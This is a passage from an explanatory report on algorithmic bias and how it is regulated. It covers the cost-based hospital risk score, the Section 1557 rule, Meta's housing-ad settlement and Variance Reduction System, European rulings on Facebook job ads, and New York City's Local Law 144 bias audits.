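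Human review had done much less, correcting only a small part of the bias even though the doctors had each patient's records in front of them. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same share of patients at each score level but chosen them at random, 18.3% would have been Black. If it had instead chosen those with the worst predicted health at each level, the figure would have been 26.9%.

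### Biased samples and proxy inputs

The hospital score already predicted Black patients' costs well. Training it on more of their records would have made those predictions more accurate but still left sick Black patients below the threshold. Collecting more records can help when a model predicts badly for Black patients because its training data contain too few of them. The developer can also give the existing records more weight, which Amsterdam tried with its welfare fraud model.

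The effect of proxy inputs is harder to separate from the effect of the target. In the $5,000 example, suppose the model's only input is the number of conditions, and each group has equally many patients at every number. That input doesn't distinguish the groups, so the model predicts $850 per condition for everyone and admits patients from both groups at six conditions. Adding last year's costs as an input brings the disparity back, because those costs show who tends to cost less. The real tool did use past costs, so its inputs probably contributed to the bias in the score. The three retrained models still show that the target itself mattered, because the Black share changed when the researchers changed only the target.

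The same problem can arise wherever the recorded outcome differs from the one people care about. Obermeyer and colleagues mention policing models that predict recorded crime, which partly reflects where the police look, and hiring models that predict supervisors' ratings. Facebook's ad delivery has a related problem because it maximises engagement.

### Could the new target be biased too?

A diagnosis enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor and the doctor notices the condition. Black patients in the sample had fewer outpatient visits than White patients (4.31 a year compared with 4.94), despite being sicker. A count of recorded conditions may therefore miss more illness among Black patients, and a model that predicts the count would reproduce the error.

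This objection is right, but it doesn't make all targets equally bad. Suppose the hospital in the example admits anyone with at least five recorded conditions, and doctors record every condition in group A but only 90% of those in group B. A typical patient in group B then needs six conditions to be admitted, which is unfair but much better than the eight needed under the cost rule. If doctors record only 70%, the patient again needs eight. At low enough rates, the new target is worse than cost. The choice of target therefore depends on whether the records understate group B's illness by more than spending does, which a hospital can investigate.

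Laboratory results are one way to check whether the count of recorded conditions misses illness, because a blood sugar reading doesn't depend on whether a doctor wrote "diabetes" in the file, although somebody has to order the test. If Black patients with five recorded conditions have worse results than White patients with five, the count is probably missing illness. In the 2019 study, both the laboratory results and the counted conditions showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the main finding does not rest on diagnoses alone.

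A hospital could also defend cost as the right target because these programmes are partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable, and a Society of Actuaries review of the ten most widely used tools measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. But the programmes mostly work by preventing medical crises, and the evidence does not show that they reduce costs overall. Avoidable cost would have fitted the financial aim better, and retraining the model to predict it raised the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%. That alternative would make the original target hard to justify under a law against indirect discrimination.

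### The Section 1557 duty

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule applying this duty to "patient care decision support tools". The eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) defines these as anything, automated or not, that a hospital, insurer or other covered body uses to support clinical decisions. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, a law firm's summary, reports that HHS includes screening and risk assessment tools, so the 2019 score would very likely qualify. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* notes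 that many other health care tools do not. HHS asked for comments on whether to extend the rule to tools that don't directly affect patient care.

The rule adds two duties to its general prohibition, effective 1 May 2025 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024). Covered bodies must make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. For each tool they find, they must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination. The rule sets no numerical limit on disparities.

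These duties depend on a tool's inputs, so they are poorly suited to a problem that came from the target. They would cover the 2019 score only because it used age and sex. If the developers removed those two fields and the tool had no input measuring disability, a hospital would no longer have to identify it or mitigate its risks, even if it still predicted cost. The general prohibition would still apply.

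A court challenge to other parts of the rule left its provisions on decision tools in place. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down provisions that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those provisions, which do not include the section on decision tools, and confirms that the rest of the rule remains in force.

A change to a different set of regulations has probably weakened it more. The Section 1557 rule relies on HHS's regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for its specific prohibitions on race discrimination. In July 2026 HHS ended disparate-impact liability under those regulations and removed, among other provisions, the ban on criteria that have the effect of discriminating by race, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) explains. Patients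 cannot easily challenge such criteria themselves, because the Supreme Court held in 2001 that individuals may not sue over disparate impact under Title VI. The change does not affect the separate regulations on sex, age and disability.

HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. Intent would be difficult to show on the facts of the 2019 study. The developers had excluded race and chosen the same target as much of the industry, and the manufacturer helped look for a fix when the researchers showed it the disparity.

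## Facebook's ad delivery and the 2022 settlement

Facebook's advertising system can disadvantage a group for much the same reason as the hospital score. Its models predict who will respond to an ad, and past responses differ by sex and race. An employer can therefore target a job ad at every adult in a state, yet most of the people who see it may be men. In 2022 the US government sued Facebook's owner, Meta, over housing ads. The settlement set a numerical limit on the disparity, which few anti-discrimination statutes do.

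### The auction

An advertiser supplies an ad's text and image, chooses an audience and sets a budget. Whenever Facebook has space to show an ad to someone in that audience, it runs an auction among the ads aimed at that person. Facebook usually bids on the advertiser's behalf, trying to get as many clicks, or whatever other result the advertiser asked for, as the budget will buy.

The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the ranking formula as

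total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will click. The quality score rates the ad's content. Meta's models control all three figures, and the advertiser sees none of them.

Suppose a garage wants to hire a mechanic, and Facebook bids $2 per click for the garage's ad. The strongest competing ad is a shoe ad worth 6 cents.

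| | Shown to a man | Shown to a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Bid per click | $2 | $2 |
| Estimated action rate | 3% | 2% |
| Bid × rate | 6 cents | 4 cents |
| Quality score | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| Total value of the job ad | 7 cents | 5 cents |
| Winner | Job ad | Shoe ad |

The predictions differ by only one percentage point, but the man sees the job ad and the woman doesn't. If the best competing ad were always worth 6 cents, no woman in the audience would see the job ad. In practice, the value of the best competing ad varies from one auction to the next, so the audience that sees the job ad is usually skewed rather than all male.

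Prices can have the same effect even when the predictions are equal. If the model also expected 3% of women to click, the job ad would be worth 7 cents for everyone. But if shops pay more to reach women, and the top competing ad for women is worth 8 cents, the garage's ad still reaches only men.

### Same audience, different ads

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested both effects by spending more than $8,500 on ads as ordinary customers. To test the effect of price, they ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at the lowest budgets and under 45% male at the highest. This is consistent with women costing more to reach, so that a low-budget ad loses the auctions for them.

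The researchers then kept the budget fixed and changed the ad content. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience more than 75% male, and a cosmetics ad reached one more than 90% female. Most of the difference came from the image. When they swapped the two images six and a half hours into a run, the proportions reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

Facebook was therefore probably classifying the images automatically, without waiting for clicks. To test this, the researchers made photographs 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the file still contained the picture. Among all US users, stereotypically masculine pictures went to an audience that was about 60% male and feminine ones to an audience about 45% male, whether or not a person could see the picture.

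Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so Ali and colleagues inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to upload a list of white voters from some parts of the state, such as Raleigh, and Black voters from others, such as Charlotte. Facebook reported each viewer's region, so the researchers could count a viewer in Raleigh as white and one in Charlotte as Black. About a tenth of deliveries went outside the chosen regions, and the researchers could not classify those by race.

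The researchers ran ads for jobs in eleven occupations for 24 hours, with the same target audience and budget for each ad. The lumber job ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi company ads was 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads varied less, from 51% to 72% Black, with little difference by sex. The researchers ran each housing ad again on a list with the regions reversed, to account for the possibility that people in Charlotte and Raleigh wanted different homes.

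The job ads ran at the same time and faced the same competitors, so something about the ads must explain the differences in their audiences. But the experiment could not show what a fair audience would have been. Only Facebook knew how many men and women were online that day, and it could argue that more men than women are qualified for jobs cutting down trees.

### Two jobs with the same requirements

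Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed an experiment to rule out that explanation. They advertised pairs of jobs that needed similar qualifications, at employers whose workforces differ by sex. Domino's delivery drivers are 98% male, whereas more than half of Instacart's are female. Women hold 35% of technical jobs at Netflix and perhaps as few as 14% at Nvidia. The third pair was sales jobs at a jeweller and a car dealership. (The Domino's figure comes from a British pay report, although the ads ran in North Carolina, but the test only needs the direction of the difference to be right.)

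If only qualifications mattered, both ads in a pair should reach about the same proportion of women. On Facebook, they didn't in any of the nine trials, which tested three pairs of ads on three audiences each. The differences matched the gender makeup of the existing workforces, so Instacart's ad reached relatively more women than Domino's.

On LinkedIn, one of nine trials showed a barely statistically significant difference, in the opposite direction from the one the researchers expected. A system with no skew would produce at least one statistically significant result in nine tests about 37% of the time. The LinkedIn tests were less sensitive, though, so they could have missed a real skew. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex and hides locations with very few viewers, so in one set of trials the researchers could not tell the sex of 31% to 44% of viewers.

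For these ads, the researchers asked the platforms to find people likely to apply or click, as most employers would. When they instead asked Facebook to show the ads to as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but were still significant in seven of the nine trials. An employer's choice of objective can therefore make the skew worse, but Facebook's system produces some skew even when the employer asks only for a large audience.

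The design controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may be more likely to click on Instacart's ad than on Domino's. Such a difference is a weaker defence of skewed delivery for a job ad than for a shoe ad, because a woman who would like to deliver pizza may never hear of the job if other women ignored similar ads.

### A numerical limit for housing ads

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with housing discrimination in 2019, and the Justice Department took the case to court in June 2022. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, it was the first case the United States had filed against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The suit challenged Facebook's options for choosing an ad's audience, a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and the ad delivery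 algorithm.

Meta settled without admitting liability. It paid $115,054, which the U.S. Department of Justice describes as the maximum penalty available under the Fair Housing Act at the time. It also agreed to withdraw the similar-audience tool for housing ads and to build a Variance Reduction System that would make the audience that saw a housing ad more closely resemble the audience the advertiser had targeted.

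The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines an ad's eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. People count in proportion to the number of ads they saw, so someone who saw 900 ads counts three times as much as someone who saw 300. A group that spends little time on Facebook therefore has a small share of the eligible audience, and Meta does not have to make up for that.

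Meta compares each group's eligible share with its share of the ad's impressions, meaning the times the ad appeared on a screen:

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum covers men and women for sex, and African American, Hispanic, white and all other users for race. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, but 40% of impressions go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. Meta would have to move a tenth of all impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience.

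Individual ads may exceed the limit as long as enough others meet it. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) listed the share of ads that must meet the limit, called coverage, in three stages. The table gives the final targets, due by the end of 2023, and the results for May to August 2024. The results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), the fifth report by Guidehouse, the outside reviewer.

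| Variance limit | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but the limits still allow large disparities. In the 40/60 example, men get only two thirds as many impressions as women relative to their share of the eligible audience, an impact ratio of 0.67. The disparity can be much larger for small groups. If Black users make up 13% of the eligible audience, an ad can deliver 3% of its impressions to them, shift the other 10 percentage points to white users, and still meet the 10% limit. A limit on each group's ratio would have prevented this, although random variation would make the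 ratio hard to measure for ads with few impressions.

### Adjusting the bids

The Variance Reduction System works by multiplying the bid. In the garage example, multiplying the bid for women by 1.5 raises it to $3. The job ad's total value for a woman becomes $3 × 2% + 1 cent, or 7 cents, so it now beats the shoe ad.

The model that chooses whether to raise or lower a bid receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the ad's measured variance so far, but not the viewer's sex or race. Meta trained it to predict which change would reduce that variance. This can work only if the summary carries some information about sex and race. Meta is therefore using proxies for these characteristics to reduce a disparity, although proxies also make it hard to prevent discrimination by deleting a characteristic from a model's inputs.

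### Estimating race

Meta doesn't ask US users their race, so it estimates race from surname and postal area using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a user with that surname lives in an area that is home to 3 of every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 10,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that the user is Black is 1.2/(1.2 + 0.6), or 67%. Meta assigns a race when the probability reaches 50%, so it would count this user as Black.

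These estimates will sometimes be wrong, and the errors tend to make disparities look smaller. Suppose an ad reaches 30% of Black users and 50% of white users, but a fifth of the people in each estimated group belong to the other. If those errors are unrelated to who sees the ad, the measured rates are 34% and 46%, so a 20-point gap looks like 12 points.

Meta also uses a form of differential privacy, adding random noise to the counts by estimated race so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. Imana and colleagues question the need for this, because anyone who knows a person's surname and postal area can make the same estimate. They also write that Meta did not tell the reviewer how much noise it adds. That seems to be wrong, since Guidehouse reports that the compliance agreement between Meta and the Justice Department defines the noise settings. But Meta's public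 descriptions of the system omit these settings, which makes it harder for other researchers to check the results.

### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as reviewer, the Justice Department consented, and Meta paid the firm's fees. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse the impression counts for each housing ad, broken down by sex and estimated race. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and coverage, and in the 2024 report its figures matched Meta's exactly. The match shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but not that the impression counts were right.

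Guidehouse had no data on individual users for the reporting period, so it tested Meta's methods on an artificial dataset. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, raising the threshold for assigning race from 50% to 60% reduced the share within the 5% limit from 54.1% to 52.2% but increased the share within the 10% limit from 78.6% to 80.5%. The noise in Meta's version may explain part of the difference. Meta's real results beat the target for the 5% limit by 7.2 percentage points, so a change of this size would not have put it in breach.

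It also checked what would happen if every ad with a doubtful count or sample had failed. Coverage for race at the 10% limit fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the 80.1% target. But it was generous in treating a sample of 385 users as large enough to represent an eligible audience, because a sample that size has a sampling error of 5 percentage points, as large as the stricter variance limit. This probably mattered little, since Meta aimed for samples of 6,000 and only about 0.5% of ads ever had a sample of 385 or fewer.

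The settlement allowed Guidehouse to request any further information it considered necessary, and the court could settle disputes. But Guidehouse's job was to verify the agreed metrics, so it had little reason to run test ads or ask what the system cost advertisers.

### Testing the system from outside

Imana and colleagues tested the Variance Reduction System in 2025 by running the same ad with and without it. Facebook requires advertisers to label housing ads, so the researchers could not run a real housing ad without the label. Instead, they used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and two universities, and labelled one copy of each as housing to turn the system on. They ran 36 pairs of ads, targeting lists of North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. Each ad ran for 24 hours with a $20 budget.

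The system reduced variance. All 18 pairs that measured race had a variance above 10% without it and below 10% with it, and 15 of them fell below 5%. There was less room for improvement on sex, since 15 of 18 pairs were already below 5% without the system.

These results are partly circular. The researchers could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads that had the system turned on, and those ads would fall close to their own average. But the researchers also checked how many people on their lists Facebook had matched to accounts. By that measure the audience was 43% Black, close to the 42% estimated from delivery, so the main finding is probably sound.

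Ads with the system turned on reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.0%. These are largely the same finding, because reaching fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person. The garage example shows why this can happen, since Meta narrowed the gap by bidding more of the advertiser's money to reach the woman.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but it seemed to have much less effect there. The researchers ran the hair product ad under each label. With no label, 60–65% of its audience was Black. The housing label lowered this to 43–44%. The job and credit labels lowered it only to 55–60% and left the variance above 10%. This test used one product with three audiences, so it is weak evidence about job ads in general, but it suggests that Meta worked harder where it had a binding target.

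The researchers also tried splitting a $20 budget into four separate $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. This usually reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did, at a lower cost per person, and it is much easier to explain to an advertiser. But Meta would have to sort individual users by estimated race to offer this to its customers. The present system avoids such sorting, which could create legal problems.

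### What the metric misses

Meta could meet the targets without showing the ad to more people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. The impressions are split evenly, so the variance is zero if the eligible audience is half men and half women. Counting the people reached instead of impressions would fix this.

Meta could also lower the variance by showing the ad to fewer people in the favoured group. If it cuts the garage's bid for men to $1.50, the ad is worth 5.5 cents and loses to the shoe ad, so neither the man nor the woman sees the job. Something similar happened with the hair product ad. In four of the six pairs of groups, both groups saw less of the ad with the system on.

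Coverage is measured by the number of ads, so an ad with a thousand impressions counts as much as one with a million. The race target lets 19% of ads exceed the 10% limit. Using about 33,000 political ads, chosen because Meta publishes their budgets and audiences, Imana and colleagues showed that if the ads over the limit were the largest 19%, they would account for 79% of all impressions. There is no evidence that Meta picked ads this way, but the reviewer could have checked by comparing the sizes of the ads that met the limit with those that did not. Separate targets for large and small ads would prevent Meta from doing this.

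Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the system ignores disability, national origin and combinations of characteristics. Suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of the eligible audience, and an ad is shown only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers. Its variance is zero for both race and sex, even though no Black women see it.

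### The end of the term

The settlement was due to expire on 27 June 2026, ending both Meta's obligations and the government's promise not to bring another Fair Housing Act case over the same allegations. As of November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the court docket showed no request for an extension and no filings after January 2023. Unless the parties have since agreed to an extension, Meta no longer has to run the system, meet the targets or pay a reviewer.

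The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta's ads, and the government could sue over new conduct. A case based on statistical disparities alone looks unlikely because many federal agencies have abandoned disparate impact. Outsiders can still check whether the system is on by repeating the paired test, which required ad budgets of at most $1,440 for all 36 pairs in the 2025 study.

### The Dutch and French findings on job ads

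Global Witness, a campaign group, placed test job ads on Facebook in the Netherlands, France and four other countries. According to a CNN report carried by KVIA, ads for mechanics were shown mostly to men and ads for preschool teachers mostly to women. Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, and Fondation des Femmes in France brought four complaints based on the results.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. The Institute did not need to see the algorithm, because the test results were enough to require an explanation. Meta failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. European law can shift the burden of proof in this way, as the Deliveroo case also illustrates. The Institute found that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm to stop it reinforcing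 stereotypes (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

In 2025, the French Defender of Rights, a public authority that handles discrimination complaints, also found indirect sex discrimination in Facebook's job ads. It too judged the system by who saw the ads, without inspecting the code.

This approach suits a black-box system because the complainant only has to show a pattern, and the company, which can inspect the system, has to explain it. It also avoids Guidehouse's problem of checking a provider's compliance using figures the provider supplied. But neither the Dutch nor the French body can force Meta to comply, and European equal treatment law does not specify how balanced an ad's audience must be. Meta could therefore change its algorithm and still not know whether it had changed it enough.

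## New York City's compulsory bias audits for hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 specifies how to measure disparities in hiring tools and requires employers to publish the results. It sets no limit on those disparities, unlike Meta's settlement, which limited how far the audience for a housing ad could differ from the eligible audience. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

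### What employers must do

An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool counts only if the employer relies on its score, category or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A company that gives a résumé score 40% of the weight and an interview 60% therefore doesn't need an audit, but it would if it reversed the weights.

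The law covers only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. It doesn't cover Facebook's delivery of job ads, which affects who applies.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors. Cen and Alur point out that it also leaves auditors to decide how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect.

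The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown. The groups are two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the fourteen combinations of the two. The audit does not have to cover age or disability.

An employer that skips the audit or fails to notify applicants faces a fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law has no penalty for a bad audit result. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply.

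### Impact ratios for selections and scores

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

In an example from the city's rule, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%). White applicants have the highest rate, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6/51.7, or 0.84.

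Some tools only score applicants and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The auditor then doesn't need to know each employer's cut-off, but the result can miss a disparity among the top candidates. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews the 20 highest scorers, 15 men and 5 women, the ratio for interviews is 5%/15%, or 0.33.

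In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) call the median an unrealistic choice for this reason. They recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores.

### The four-fifths rule

The usual benchmark for an impact ratio, 0.8, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Under the Guidelines, the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has called this threshold "merely a rule of thumb". An employer can still justify a tool with a ratio below 0.8, or lose in court over one with a higher ratio.

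In August, Maurer (2026) reported in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* that the EEOC had proposed rescinding the Guidelines. The National Law Review gave January 2027 as the projected effective date. Rescission would not change the city's audits, because the city's rule has its own formula and doesn't mention 0.8.

The impact ratio measures how large a disparity is, whereas a significance test shows whether chance could plausibly explain it. Suppose one employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. The ratio is 0.6, well below four fifths, but the margin of error on the 20-point gap is 42 points, so chance could plausibly explain it. Another employer selects 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,800 of 10,000 women. Its ratio is 0.96, but the margin of error on the 2-point gap is only 1.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A regulator that looked only at the ratio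 would investigate the first employer and ignore the second.

The ratio is also a poor measure of differences in rejection rates. A tool that rejects 5% of men and 10% of women has an impact ratio of 0.95, although women are twice as likely to be rejected.

Impact ratios are least reliable for small groups. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and Wright and colleagues found that published audits left out 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly for indigenous groups. Omitting these ratios makes statistical sense in a single audit, but it may mean that nobody ever measures how the tools treat these groups. Auditors could combine several years of data instead.

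### Combining data from several employers

New York City lets employers pool their records of using a hiring tool into one audit, even if they used the tool to fill different types of jobs.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 60 of 100 (60%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Employer B | 270 of 900 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Pooled | 330 of 1,000 (33%) | 380 of 1,000 (38%) | 1.00 |

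Both employers select women at two thirds the rate of men, but the pooled data show a higher selection rate for women. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because most women applied to A, which selects more of its applicants, while most men applied to B. The pooled audit would show a ratio of 0.87 for men, giving a reader no reason to suspect that either employer's tool disadvantages women.

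Pooling can also produce a disparity that neither employer has. If A selected 60% of each sex and B selected 20%, the pooled rates for the same applicants would be 24% for men and 56% for women, a ratio of 0.43 for men.

An auditor can avoid both errors by comparing men and women within each employer before averaging. If A and B get equal weight in the first example, the average rates are 45% for men and 30% for women, and the ratio is again 0.67. Pooling is still useful because a small employer may have too few applicants for a precise estimate. But the auditor has to keep track of which employer each person applied to, and the published summary should show how applicants were distributed across employers.

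Gerchick and colleagues found that readers often could not tell how much of the data in an audit came from the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and these audits seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses.

### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In the city's example, the tool also assessed 250 people whose sex or race was unknown, and the calculations leave them out. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024, and 83% of them also lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Several were missing this data for far more applicants than they had it for.

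To show how much this could matter, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest selection rates that a group could have if all x of the unknown applicants belonged to it:

selected/(applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x)/(applicants + x)

In the city's example, the rate for Black applicants could be as low as 170/640 (26.6%) or as high as 420/640 (65.6%). If the rate for white applicants stays at 51.7%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27, compared with the reported 0.84.

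It is very unlikely that all 250 people are Black. But if the unknown applicants had the same racial mix as the others, about 38 would be Black, and if the tool had rejected all 38, the ratio would fall to 0.77. Across the published audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8 under the first assumption and 28% under the second.

The tool's decisions on these people are on record, even without data on their race. If the audit reported that the tool had selected 120 of the 250, the possible range would narrow to between 0.63 and 1.10. Gerchick and colleagues recommend publishing this selection rate, which the law doesn't require. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes a nine-item reporting standard that also needs no demographic data beyond what the institution already holds.

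Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list data requirements and reliability among the problems that their audit firm, Eticas, had while building software for these audits. Auditors interviewed by other researchers described serious difficulty getting the data they thought they needed.

The city forbids auditors to fill in missing race or sex data with estimates like those Meta makes from surnames and postal areas. Estimates would introduce errors, but leaving out applicants with missing data can bias the result, because those who don't state their race may fare differently from those who do.

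An employer with too few records can use invented or borrowed "test data" instead, and 16% of the audit reports used it. Gerchick and colleagues found applicant scores that came from a random number function, so auditing those scores could not show how the tool treats real applicants.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Among the 267 with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

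The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use a hiring tool, or may give its score too little weight for the law to apply. Others may have posted an audit that the students didn't find. Or they may have paid for an audit, disliked the result and illegally kept it off their website. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may be right, but only they know how much weight they give the tool. Wright and colleagues suggest defining covered tools by their purpose, which an outsider could check more easily.

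The published audits probably make hiring tools look better than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. But audit firms said in a companion study that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them.

Gerchick and colleagues examined more audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because a full audit has 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, 42% of audits would still contain at least one ratio below that threshold.

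### The Comptroller's findings

The city has done little to find employers that break the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement. According to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the city had examined 32 companies and found one breach, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential breaches. The review called enforcement "ineffective", and DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons.

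Complaint handling matters because the department relies on complaints and, according to Wright and colleagues, the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody told them it had scored them. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The city has committed to most of them, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports. (DCI conducts these audits, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement.)

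Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes how some employers stopped using the tools even without enforcement. That removes any bias in the tools, but applicants may be no better off if the people who replace them are more biased, and the law does not require audits of those people's decisions.

### Cover for bad tools, or evidence against them

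The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives a company credit for fairness that it hasn't earned. HireVue advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit. Critics then questioned the auditor's independence and the scope of the audit, and readers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to see it. (The same paper wrongly describes New York's law as fining employers for biased systems. A vendor would benefit if its customers made the same mistake.)

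Audits under Local Law 144 lend some support to this worry. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor who declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for most applicants. Another audit used only test data, and its dashboard marked every result green.

The best argument for the law is that the published numbers can be used as evidence. Without the law, a federal agency would usually see an employer's selection rates only after someone complained. A rejected applicant can now cite a low impact ratio in a lawsuit, and researchers can show how missing data might change that ratio.

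This is true of audits that employers publish, but the threat of a lawsuit also discourages them from publishing. A single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year in fines, and Wright and colleagues note that a discrimination case can cost much more. Employers would find it harder to hide a bad result if they had to file the audit in a public register before using the tool, as Gerchick and colleagues propose. The city could then treat an unregistered tool as a breach, if it also settled which tools the law covers.

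### Is it legal to correct the tool?

An employer that sees a low impact ratio may want to change its tool, but American legal scholars disagree about whether the law allows it. Kroll and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in Ricci v. DeStefano might stop companies from correcting an algorithm after an audit. They concluded that companies should design algorithms to be fair from the start.

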